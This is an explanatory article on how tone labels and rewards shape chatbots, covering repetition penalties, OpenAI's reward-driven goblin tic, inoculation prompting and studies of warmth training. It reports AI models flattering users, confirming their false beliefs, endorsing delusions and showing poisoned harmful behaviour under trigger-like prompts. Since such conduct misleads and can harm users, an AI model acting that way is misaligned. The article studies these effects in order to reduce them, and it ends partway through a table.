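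A strict filter can also make a model's writing monotonous. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write less toxic text. They sorted its output into five equal groups by toxicity. Training on only the least toxic group made toxic output rarer than training on all five groups with a label for each. But it also produced fewer distinct word pairs relative to the length of the text (0.43, compared with 0.79) and higher perplexity (21.9, compared with 12.7). The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted to the least toxic group. The effect may be smaller in larger models, but a developer who keeps only the friendliest replies should check whether the chatbot has started to repeat them.

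### Penalising repetition

A model can repeat itself even when its training data rarely does, and filtering the data can't remove that repetition. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on Wikipedia articles. In 100-word passages from those articles, only 0.6% of the four-word sequences were duplicates. When the model continued an article by always choosing the most probable next word, 44% were. One continuation repeated "We're going to crash" until it reached the length limit.

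Their solution, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$-\sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $C$ is the set of words to discourage at this point. A discouraged word with a probability of 90% adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with a probability of 10% adds 0.1. The researchers put every earlier word in $C$, except the correct next word. In a second stage, they had the model write continuations and penalised the words that formed repeated sequences.

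The first stage reduced duplicates from 44% to 28%, and the two stages together reduced them to 6%. Crowdworkers found the resulting text more natural than the original model's in 82% of comparisons. These comparisons used a different method of choosing words.

The first stage is rather crude, because it discourages even words like "the" that most texts need to repeat. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) adds that it can make irrelevant words more likely. According to Welleck and colleagues' own analysis, this is because, with the penalty at full weight, if a discouraged word has a probability above 50%, the update makes every other word more likely, whether or not it makes sense.

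Unlikelihood training penalises specific words, but an affective label usually applies to a whole reply. Quark can use whole-reply labels. The model generates text, a program scores it, and the researchers sort it into equal groups by score. They then fine-tune the model on the texts, each preceded by a token for its group, use the best group's token to generate new text, and repeat the process. This is conditioning on examples that the model generates afresh each round, including the repetitive ones that See and colleagues' data lacked.

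Lu and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-2, again choosing the most probable word each time.

| Training | Duplicate word pairs | Overall rating by people (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69% | 1.96 |
| Quark | 40% | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24% | 3.00 |
| Quark and unlikelihood | 19% | 3.87 |

Unlikelihood did better than Quark alone, probably because it penalises the repeated words directly. Quark is more useful for a quality like friendliness, which a program can't detect by looking for particular words.

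### Formulaic sympathy

Today's chatbots rarely get stuck on a phrase like this, but they can still follow the same formula in every conversation. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, studied replies to people who had asked for support on Reddit. They identified ten tactics in the replies, such as validating feelings, paraphrasing and giving advice, and looked for common sequences. The models typically began by paraphrasing the person's problem and validating their feelings, sometimes after expressing sympathy, as in "I'm really sorry to hear that". They then alternated between advice or information and reassurance.

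This template matched 83–90% of replies from three models, compared with 40% of replies by paid writers with a background in psychology. The researchers had designed the template using those replies, so they also tested it on 1,000 new posts with newer models. It matched 60–83% of the models' replies but only 6% of highly rated Reddit comments. The comparison with Reddit exaggerates the difference, because 68% of the commenters shared their own experience, which the template doesn't include. The paid writers shared their own experience much less often, and their replies still varied more than the models'.

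Even so, people rated the models' replies as more empathic than the paid writers', with averages of 4.14–4.20 compared with 3.71. If a developer keeps the replies rated most empathic, most of them may follow the template. Filtering out replies labelled "repetitive" won't remove them either if annotators see only one conversation at a time.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the conversation needs at that point. To identify one, a reader has to compare many similar conversations or see it repeated in a long one. A frequent pattern isn't necessarily a tic, since a chatbot may have good reason to paraphrase a complicated problem before giving advice. A developer could label each reply's structure and limit how many training examples share it. Keeping more replies that begin with a question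 would be a reasonable start, because the models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first comparison rarely asked questions.

### Turning labels into rewards

In reinforcement learning, a label can serve as the reward for a reply. The score may come from a classifier trained on people's labels, from a language model applying a rubric for a quality such as supportiveness, or from user reactions, such as the thumbs-up ratings OpenAI has used.

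One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several replies to the same message. Each reply's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. Training makes the tokens in replies with a positive advantage more likely and those in replies with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a chatbot writes four replies to the baker's claim about sugar, and a classifier scores their friendliness as 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the friendliest reply gets an advantage of (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.224, or about 1.34. Now suppose only the two least friendly replies are correct, and the developer adds 1 to the reward of each correct reply.

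| Friendliness | Advantage from friendliness alone | Correct? | Total reward | Advantage from total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.34 | No | 0.9 | −0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | No | 0.7 | −1.26 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | Yes | 1.5 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | −1.34 | Yes | 1.3 | 0.63 |

With the added reward, training favours the two correct replies, especially the friendlier one. But if being correct added only 0.3 to the reward, the totals would be 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, and the friendliest wrong reply would again have the highest advantage, 1.34.

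Even a large bonus makes no difference when all four replies are wrong, because none receives it. The friendliest wrong reply gets an advantage of 1.34, so training makes that reply more likely. To avoid this, the developer could reward friendliness only in correct replies. Four wrong replies would then all score zero, and the chatbot would learn nothing from them.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Friendliness scores of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 would produce exactly the same advantages as the scores in the table. If four replies are almost equally good, a classifier's slight bias towards a particular word could determine which one training favours. The update then makes that word more likely, along with the rest of the reply.

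### OpenAI's goblins

A reward for one of ChatGPT's personalities led OpenAI's models to develop a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI first noticed it in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, while investigating the model's verbal tics because users had complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

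Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. It found them concentrated among users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explained some of the difference. But mentions had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was reinforcing them.

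Staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. Comparing outputs for the same task helped rule out the possibility that some tasks called for more goblins.

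OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy instructions. To find out whether the habit had spread, staff tracked how often the model used the word during training, with and without those instructions. Both rates had risen by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the instructions rose from 1% to 3% of replies, the rate without them would rise from about 0.01% to 0.03%. This is roughly what would happen if training had made the model more inclined to use the word in general, rather than teaching it when to use it.

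The reward favoured playful replies, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model began to mention goblins more often. Some of its outputs were then used as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become a tic, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

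OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex not to mention these or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

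The evidence that the reward encouraged the model to mention goblins is strong, and the tracking suggests that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy instructions during training. It is less clear how much reused outputs added, because OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model without them. Developers who reuse a chatbot's outputs should still record the instructions behind each one, because training on a Nerdy reply without its instructions directly teaches the model to be Nerdy by default.

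### Asking for a trait to avoid learning it

OpenAI rewarded the goblins under only one set of instructions, but they spread beyond it. Inoculation prompting seems to have the opposite effect. Developers ask for an unwanted trait during training, and the model shows less of it when they later stop asking.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for testing, the model replied in English but still often used capitals. When they used an instruction to write in capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

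The researchers think this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Suppose a model would begin its answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 99% with it. Adding the instruction would make the loss on that choice fall from 4.6 to 0.01, so training would barely increase the model's tendency to use Spanish. It would still teach the model the capitals, which the instruction doesn't mention.

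In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose a rough formula for the effect:

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompted}})$$

$T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the levels of a trait before and after training, when the prompt doesn't ask for it. $T_{\text{data}}$ is its level in the training replies, and $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the level the untrained model shows when given the instruction. The constant $k$ measures how much of what the model learns with the instruction carries over to prompts without it.

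The researchers tested the formula on tones, using GPT-4.1 mini. They trained the model on replies that were both playful and brief, and asked for brevity during training so that it would learn playfulness without also learning brevity. The model became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training, and its replies became hardly any briefer. But when they tried to teach empathy without playfulness in the same way, the model learned neither.

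To see what went wrong, suppose the training replies score 80 out of 100 for both empathy and playfulness, while the untrained model scores 40 for empathy and 20 for playfulness. When asked to be playful, the untrained model scores 80 for playfulness but also 70 for empathy, because playful replies tend to be empathetic too. If $k$ is 1, training with this instruction leaves playfulness at 20, as intended, but raises empathy by only 10 points, to 50, when the developer wanted 80.

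The instruction also has to name the right trait. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which the user's answer to a maths problem was always correct, and the reply praised the user and confirmed the answer. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too. Asking for praise during training made the model praise users less afterwards, but it still agreed with their mistakes. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the agreement, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

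A developer can screen instructions before training by checking how strongly each one produces the unwanted trait in the untrained model, and whether it also produces the wanted one. For instance, someone who wants friendliness without agreement would check whether asking the model to agree also makes it friendlier. The screening isn't fully reliable, because some instructions that produced a lot of agreement still worked badly in training.

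### Whether a label can confine a trait

Across eight traits, including empathy and enthusiasm, Wichers and colleagues found that $k$ was close to 1, meaning that what their model learned with the instruction carried over almost completely to messages without it. Inoculation worked because the instruction left the model little of the unwanted trait to learn.

This may explain the goblins as well. In its Nerdy instructions, OpenAI asked the model to be playful but didn't ask it to mention goblins. The model presumably mentioned them too rarely at first to earn the most reward, so training taught it to mention them more, and the habit carried over to other conversations. An instruction to mention goblins in every reply might have worked as an inoculation, but someone would have had to know about the problem in advance.

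This explanation is tentative because both inoculation papers tested only supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning examples contain a fixed amount of a trait, whereas a reward may keep favouring more of it. However, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its production models.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a goblin dataset that could help test the explanation. A small model answered 10,000 prompts under instructions to be nerdy and always include a goblin, and the researchers kept only the replies that included one. When asked for the time in Perth, for example, the model brought up the ancient wisdom of the goblins. Because the instructions explicitly ask for goblins, keeping the instructions in place during training would be closer to inoculation than to what OpenAI did. If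 the explanation is right, the goblins should spread much less when the instructions are kept than when they are removed.

Training on contrasting examples is a more direct way to confine a trait. In another of Tan and colleagues' experiments, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half came with an instruction to speak Spanish. The model reliably answered in French when the instruction was absent, because the French examples had taught it what to do in that case. OpenAI's Nerdy reward didn't apply to ordinary conversations, so it didn't teach the model how to behave in them. A developer training a playful personality should therefore include ordinary conversations and reward the default tone in those.

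*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) supports a similar mixture. On average across six experiments, giving some examples a neutral prompt instead of the inoculation prompt preserved more of the wanted trait and reduced leakage, the appearance of a trait where nobody requested it. In an experiment with poetic style, however, the mixture caused more leakage than using the inoculation prompt on every example, though varying the neutral prompts reduced it. Poetic style resembles a tone label more than harmful financial advice does, another of the traits tested, so the average may not hold for tone labels.

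A trait that seems confined can also reappear under prompts that only resemble the original one. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of general questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

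Inoculated models had a similar weakness. Prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring the bad behaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also found that negating the inoculation prompt, or replacing its key term with a synonym, often still produced the behaviour.

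These experiments concerned harmful behaviour, so the rates may be quite different for tone. But a developer who inoculates a chatbot with "You flatter the user" should test it with "You never flatter the user" as well as with no instruction. Many companies would put an instruction not to flatter in their system prompts, and it could make the chatbot flatter users again.

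## When labels for warmth teach agreement

A developer who trains a chatbot to be friendly may unintentionally teach it to accept users' mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this at the University of Oxford in an experiment that *Nature* published in April 2026.

### The Oxford experiment

The researchers began with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated to a public dataset. They filtered out unsuitable content, sorted the rest by type (such as factual, creative, technical or advice) and sampled equally from each type. This left 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve its exact meaning, content and accuracy.

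None of the replies carried a label. All of them were warm, so the models had no cooler replies for contrast and couldn't learn when to be warm. The method is closer to filtering for friendly replies than to conditioning. A model trained on a mixture of labelled tones might behave differently.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. They compared each original model with its fine-tuned version after two passes through the training data, by which point most of the gain in warmth had occurred. Each model answered 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative). A fourth set, Disinfo, had 125 questions about conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods. The models gave free-text answers, which GPT-4o marked.

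Warm models made more errors on every question set. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for differences between models and question sets.

The researchers then added a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the chatbot, or how much depended on the answer. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

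In another version of the test, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals'. Only part of that gap is sycophancy, because warm models also made more errors when the user suggested nothing. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports the increase across all contexts as 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 with one. Only about 3.4 points therefore depended on that belief.

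Some of the warm replies express agreement where it doesn't fit. The warm Mistral-Small was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. Its reply apologised for an earlier mix-up, included the words "You're absolutely right" and named John Swinney. There had been no earlier message, and the person who resigned was Alex Salmond.

### The averages and the headline range

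The paper's abstract gives the increase in errors as "+10 to +30 percentage points", and the University of Oxford's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, repeats the range as a key finding. But the average increase on plain questions was below 10 points, and none of the averages above is close to 30. The breakdown by model in the earlier version of the paper explains most of the difference. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate rose after warmth training, averaged over the four question sets.

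| Model | Question only | With a false belief | With sadness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

The full breakdown covers nine contexts, each with and without a false belief. The increase reached 10 points in only about a third of the combinations, nearly all from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. So "+10 to +30" seems to describe the worse cases, and 7.43 is the better figure for a typical case.

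The table also shows that the finding about sadness doesn't hold for every model. All five models became less accurate after warmth training. For Qwen-32B and both Llama models, the drop was much larger when the user was sad than when the user just asked the question, but for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o it was smaller.

### What the controls rule out

The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these standard tests would probably have missed the problem.

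Reply length doesn't explain much either. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. After adjusting for length, Ibrahim and colleagues still found an increase of 6.99 points.

In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with cold replies, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' accuracy ranged from 3 points below that of the original models to 13 points above it. This is strong evidence that, for these three models, the conversations and fine-tuning weren't enough to cause the loss of accuracy. The comparison was less exact for GPT-4o, because its cold version needed a lower learning rate to train stably.

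But the rewriting may have changed the replies' content as well as their tone. The researchers compared 50 of the 3,667 warm replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the full set (about 220 replies) could plausibly contain a changed fact or a missing caveat.

The way the researchers made the cold replies partly answers this worry. According to the earlier version of the paper, they had GPT-4o strip the warmth from the warm replies rather than rewrite the originals again. If the first rewrite had garbled a medical fact, the cold version would usually have inherited the error, yet the cold models stayed accurate. But the second rewrite removed reassurance, encouragement and validation of feelings along with the friendly tone, so the control can't show whether the tone or the validation caused the harm.

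Asking for warmth in a system prompt, without any training, can also make a model less accurate, but it doesn't always. When the researchers tried this, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B was slightly more accurate with the prompt in 15 of 18 conditions, and less accurate only when the user held a false belief and was also sad, angry or facing high stakes.

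Scoring adds a smaller uncertainty because, except on Disinfo, the researchers left out any question that a model declined to answer. The original Llama-70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version only 50, so the warm version was scored on questions that the original had declined. Even getting all of those wrong would add only about 4 percentage points to its error rate on MedQA. GPT-4o's refusals on MedQA barely changed.

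### The same conversations without a change of tone

Training a model to be cold also changes its style. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the Oxford experiment needed a control trained on the unaltered conversations. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three small models on either the original replies or warm rewrites made with the Oxford prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA.

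| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | −9.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the unchanged replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, not warmth.

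That conclusion fits their own models better than the Oxford ones. Their training did more damage even with the unchanged replies, which lowered the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 27 points, whereas the Oxford models kept their maths scores after warmth training. All their models were also small, and Llama-8B, the only model in both studies, is the one that lost general knowledge in the Oxford study too. A mismatch in the data can't easily explain why Qwen-32B and Llama-70B lost accuracy when trained on warm replies but not when trained on cold versions of the same replies.

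We can learn little about sycophancy from the new results, because the models had almost no room to get worse on the test. The original Llama, choosing between two answers, already gave the sycophantic one more than 96% of the time. Still, a developer who finds that a warm model has lost accuracy should train a second copy on the unchanged replies before concluding that the warm tone caused the loss.

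### Whether people prefer agreement

Models might also learn to agree from preference data, if the people who judge replies favour those that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), an influential early study, found that sycophancy was common across five AI assistants. Later researchers have often attributed this to human feedback.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, checked this explanation in three preference datasets. A language model judged whether each user claim was valid, then rated each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgements of whether a reply was sycophantic matched those of human experts on about 92% of test items. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

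| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and ties were the most common result in every dataset. Much of the preference comes from cases in which the user was right. A reward model trained on such data could still learn to reward agreement in general, especially if most users in the data were right.

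Chatbot Arena is a worrying exception for developers. Its voters favoured agreement most strongly when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter, such as who was to blame in a quarrel. They were often judging replies to their own messages, whereas HH-RLHF used paid workers and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. These differences in who judged the replies and why may explain some of the gap between the datasets. The researchers didn't train any models on the votes, so it is unknown how much sycophancy such training would produce.

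### Rubrics that define warmth as agreement

In a second experiment, the same researchers studied what happens when a language model scores replies for a desirable quality. They had Claude Opus write two rubrics for each of 20 values, one rewarding the value and one rewarding its opposite. The rubric for supportiveness favoured replies that "avoid expressing doubt or uncertainty that might undermine their confidence". The one for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

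The rubric for empathy is better, because it asks for validation of the user's feelings and doesn't mention the user's beliefs.

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric for 1,000 steps of GRPO, the method described in the previous section. They then tested every copy on 3,328 messages written to elicit agreement.

| Rubric used in training | Replies with inappropriate agreement |
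|---|---|
| Rewards the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Rewards the opposite | 36.93% |

The first and last figures are averages over the 20 values. For all 20, the model trained to show the value was more likely to agree inappropriately than the model trained on its opposite. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at nearly 6 points. The average difference was still growing when training ended. It rose from 1.66 points at step 500 to 2.95 at step 1,000.

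About a third of that 2.95 comes from the opposite rubrics, which rewarded behavior contrary to the value. The rubric for the opposite of social harmony, for instance, rewarded a willingness to disagree and correct. Compared with the neutral rubric, rewarding a value raised inappropriate agreement by only 2 points.

The researchers asked a language model which of 3,602 values might make a judge favour sycophancy. They then tested the top 200 on pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, and chose the final 20 from those that most often led the judge to prefer the sycophantic one. This selection matters because when they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. "Self-expression" was among those that increased it, while "realistic expectations" and "clinical precision" reduced it.

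Information about the user, as well as training, can make a chatbot more likely to agree. In a third experiment, the researchers gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points when the profile matched the user, but barely changed when it described somebody else. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Placing a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the effect. The users were synthetic, so the figures may not match those in a real product. Even so, a developer whose chatbot stores information about its users should include that information when testing for sycophancy.

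### A real tension, or bad definitions

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warmth and honesty conflict in the text that models learn from. People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so warm wording tends to appear alongside accommodating behaviour. A model that learned this pattern in pretraining might become more accommodating when trained to sound warm, even if none of the training replies endorsed a mistake. The results with system prompts fit this explanation, because prompting gave the models no new training examples.

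*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot seems, reports that people who perceived more sycophancy also consistently perceived more empathy. Annotators who label replies "empathetic" may therefore pick out sycophantic ones without meaning to.

The other explanation is that developers and researchers define warmth badly. In their rewriting prompt, the Oxford researchers asked for replies that sounded like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and included "acknowledging and validating their feelings", but they didn't ask for warm disagreement. The training conversations came from ordinary use of ChatGPT, so probably only a few involved a user with a firm but mistaken belief. The models were trained on plenty of examples of warm reassurance but may have had very few of warm correction.

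Some measures of sycophancy count warmth itself as a fault. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers had human-written replies reworded to show that the writer had listened. Almost all the new versions counted as validating or more positive on a test of social sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) gives examples of warm replies that an older scorer flags as sycophantic even though they criticise the user. One reply tells a recruiter that calling a candidate a "shoo-in" without a written offer "created real harm".

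This objection doesn't apply to the main Oxford results, because those models gave wrong answers to questions with known answers. Neither explanation fully accounts for these results, though, because most of the increase in errors occurred even when the user hadn't stated a belief for the model to agree with. Perhaps a model imitating a supportive friend is also less careful about facts, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

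The evidence suggests that warmth, as developers usually specify it, makes models somewhat more sycophantic by default, but it doesn't show that a warm chatbot has to be sycophantic. A better test would train one model on warm replies that include many corrections, another on warm replies with few, and a third on the unchanged replies. If the first model stayed warm and corrected sad, mistaken users as often as the third did, the sycophancy would be due mainly to the training data.

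### Training a warm model to disagree

Shi and colleagues tried varying the tone by task. They collected 4,803 training examples and had GPT-4o write a warm reply to each. They also had it write a second set in which only emotional-support conversations, a sixth of the total, got a warm reply. In this second set, replies to maths, logic and legal questions were direct, medical and safety replies were professional, and replies that resisted sycophancy were firm.

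Training on either set reduced factual accuracy much less than training on the ShareGPT conversations had, probably because the examples resembled the test questions. Even the uniformly warm set left Llama's scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA unchanged. The tones mattered more on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states elsewhere.

| Model | Change in honesty, all replies warm | Change in honesty, tone varied by task |
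|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −23 points | −8 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −9 points | +20 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | −13 points | −6 points |

Varying the tone gave a better result for every model, though the test has only 125 questions, so the smaller changes may be noise. It raised Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, while uniform warmth left it unchanged. Llama still gave the sycophantic answer about 90% of the time. The varied-tone versions were somewhat less empathetic than the uniformly warm ones, which scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons across three models and six automatic measures.

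This method teaches a model to be warm when comforting people and firm when correcting them. It doesn't teach the model to comfort and correct someone at the same time, as a discouraged baker with a false theory about sugar would need. Choosing the tone by topic could strengthen the link between warmth and agreement, because the training data would contain few warm corrections.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but they haven't tested this. One way to build such data is to make agreement depend only on whether the user is right. The replies below are invented.

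| The baker says | Friendly reply | Unfriendly reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Dough rises more slowly in a cold kitchen." (true) | "It does, and you've saved yourself another flat loaf by noticing. Try the airing cupboard." | "Correct. Move it somewhere warmer." |
| "Yeast can't work without added sugar." (false) | "After three weeks of flat loaves I can see why you'd suspect everything. The yeast gets its sugar from the flour, though." | "Incorrect. Yeast feeds on sugars from the flour." |

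If the dataset has equal numbers of all four kinds, agreement is no longer a confound. It needs true claims as well as false ones, because a model trained only on corrections might start contradicting users who are right. Some of the mistaken users should also be sad, because three of the Oxford models did worst when users were both sad and mistaken.

The test pairs in *FIGS* offer a useful pattern for writing these examples. For each of 50 requests for advice, the researchers wrote two replies with the same warm opening and reasoning. One reached the conclusion the facts supported, and the other sided with the user. The researchers used the pairs to check whether a judge could detect sycophancy, but a developer could also use them as preference data, with the honest reply marked as better. Since both replies are equally warm, training on that choice wouldn't penalise warmth.

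For reinforcement learning, the Oxford researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together. The friendliness scores in the previous section showed why the reward for accuracy has to be large enough to outweigh differences in tone. In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues trained one model with a reward for empathy and extra terms for length and general quality, but no reward for factual accuracy. The model became more empathetic but recalled fewer facts and did worse on belief honesty. This was a single training run, so it only hints at what a joint reward would need to prevent.

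A reward can also penalise the wrong thing. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty when a reply mirrors the user's emotion too closely:

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} - \lambda \max(0,\ s - \tau)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between the sentiment of the user's message and that of the reply, $\tau$ is the similarity allowed without a penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The suggested values are 0.3 for $\tau$ and 0.1 for $\lambda$. If the baker is miserable and the chatbot sympathises before correcting the theory about sugar, the similarity might be 0.8, and the reply would lose 0.05. A curt "Yes, yeast needs sugar" might have a similarity of only 0.2 and lose nothing, although it is the sycophantic reply. The proposal is theoretical. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy would do better to penalise agreement with false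 claims directly.

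## When labels drawn from users' reactions teach flattery and manipulation

A developer with a working product can label each reply by whether the user clicked thumbs up, how cheerful the user's next message was, or how long the conversation lasted. These labels are plentiful, cost less than paying annotators, and come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve. But a user's reaction can have several causes, as it did when people left heart reactions on farewells from Meta's chatbot.

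| Reaction | Why it might show a good reply | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | The user found the reply helpful | The reply agreed with the user or flattered them |
| Cheerful next message | The reply pleased the user | The user was already cheerful, or the reply contained welcome but false news |
| Long next message | The user is interested | The user is arguing, or explaining the problem again |
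| Long conversation | The user enjoys talking to the chatbot | The answers aren't working, or the chatbot makes it hard to leave |

All of these reactions also come too early to show whether the advice worked. If the chatbot agrees that yeast needs added sugar, the baker may click thumbs up and write, "Great, I'll add a spoonful!" By the time the baker takes another flat loaf out of the oven, the developer has already recorded the label.

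Conversation length can be an especially misleading sign of quality. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with chatbots, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which users tended to continue conversations when a chatbot endorsed their delusions. A developer who labelled long conversations as good would reward some of those endorsements.

### Choosing replies by the predicted reaction

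An early test of such labels used BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot from before the current generation of assistants. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, took 3.1 million of its replies to the public, along with the users' messages. For each type of reaction, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would get it. They then had the chatbot write 20 candidate replies, without retraining it, and used the classifier to pick the one most likely to get the desired reaction.

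Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to classify whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its answers matched their own more than 90% of the time.

| Reaction the classifier aimed for | Lead in comparisons | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
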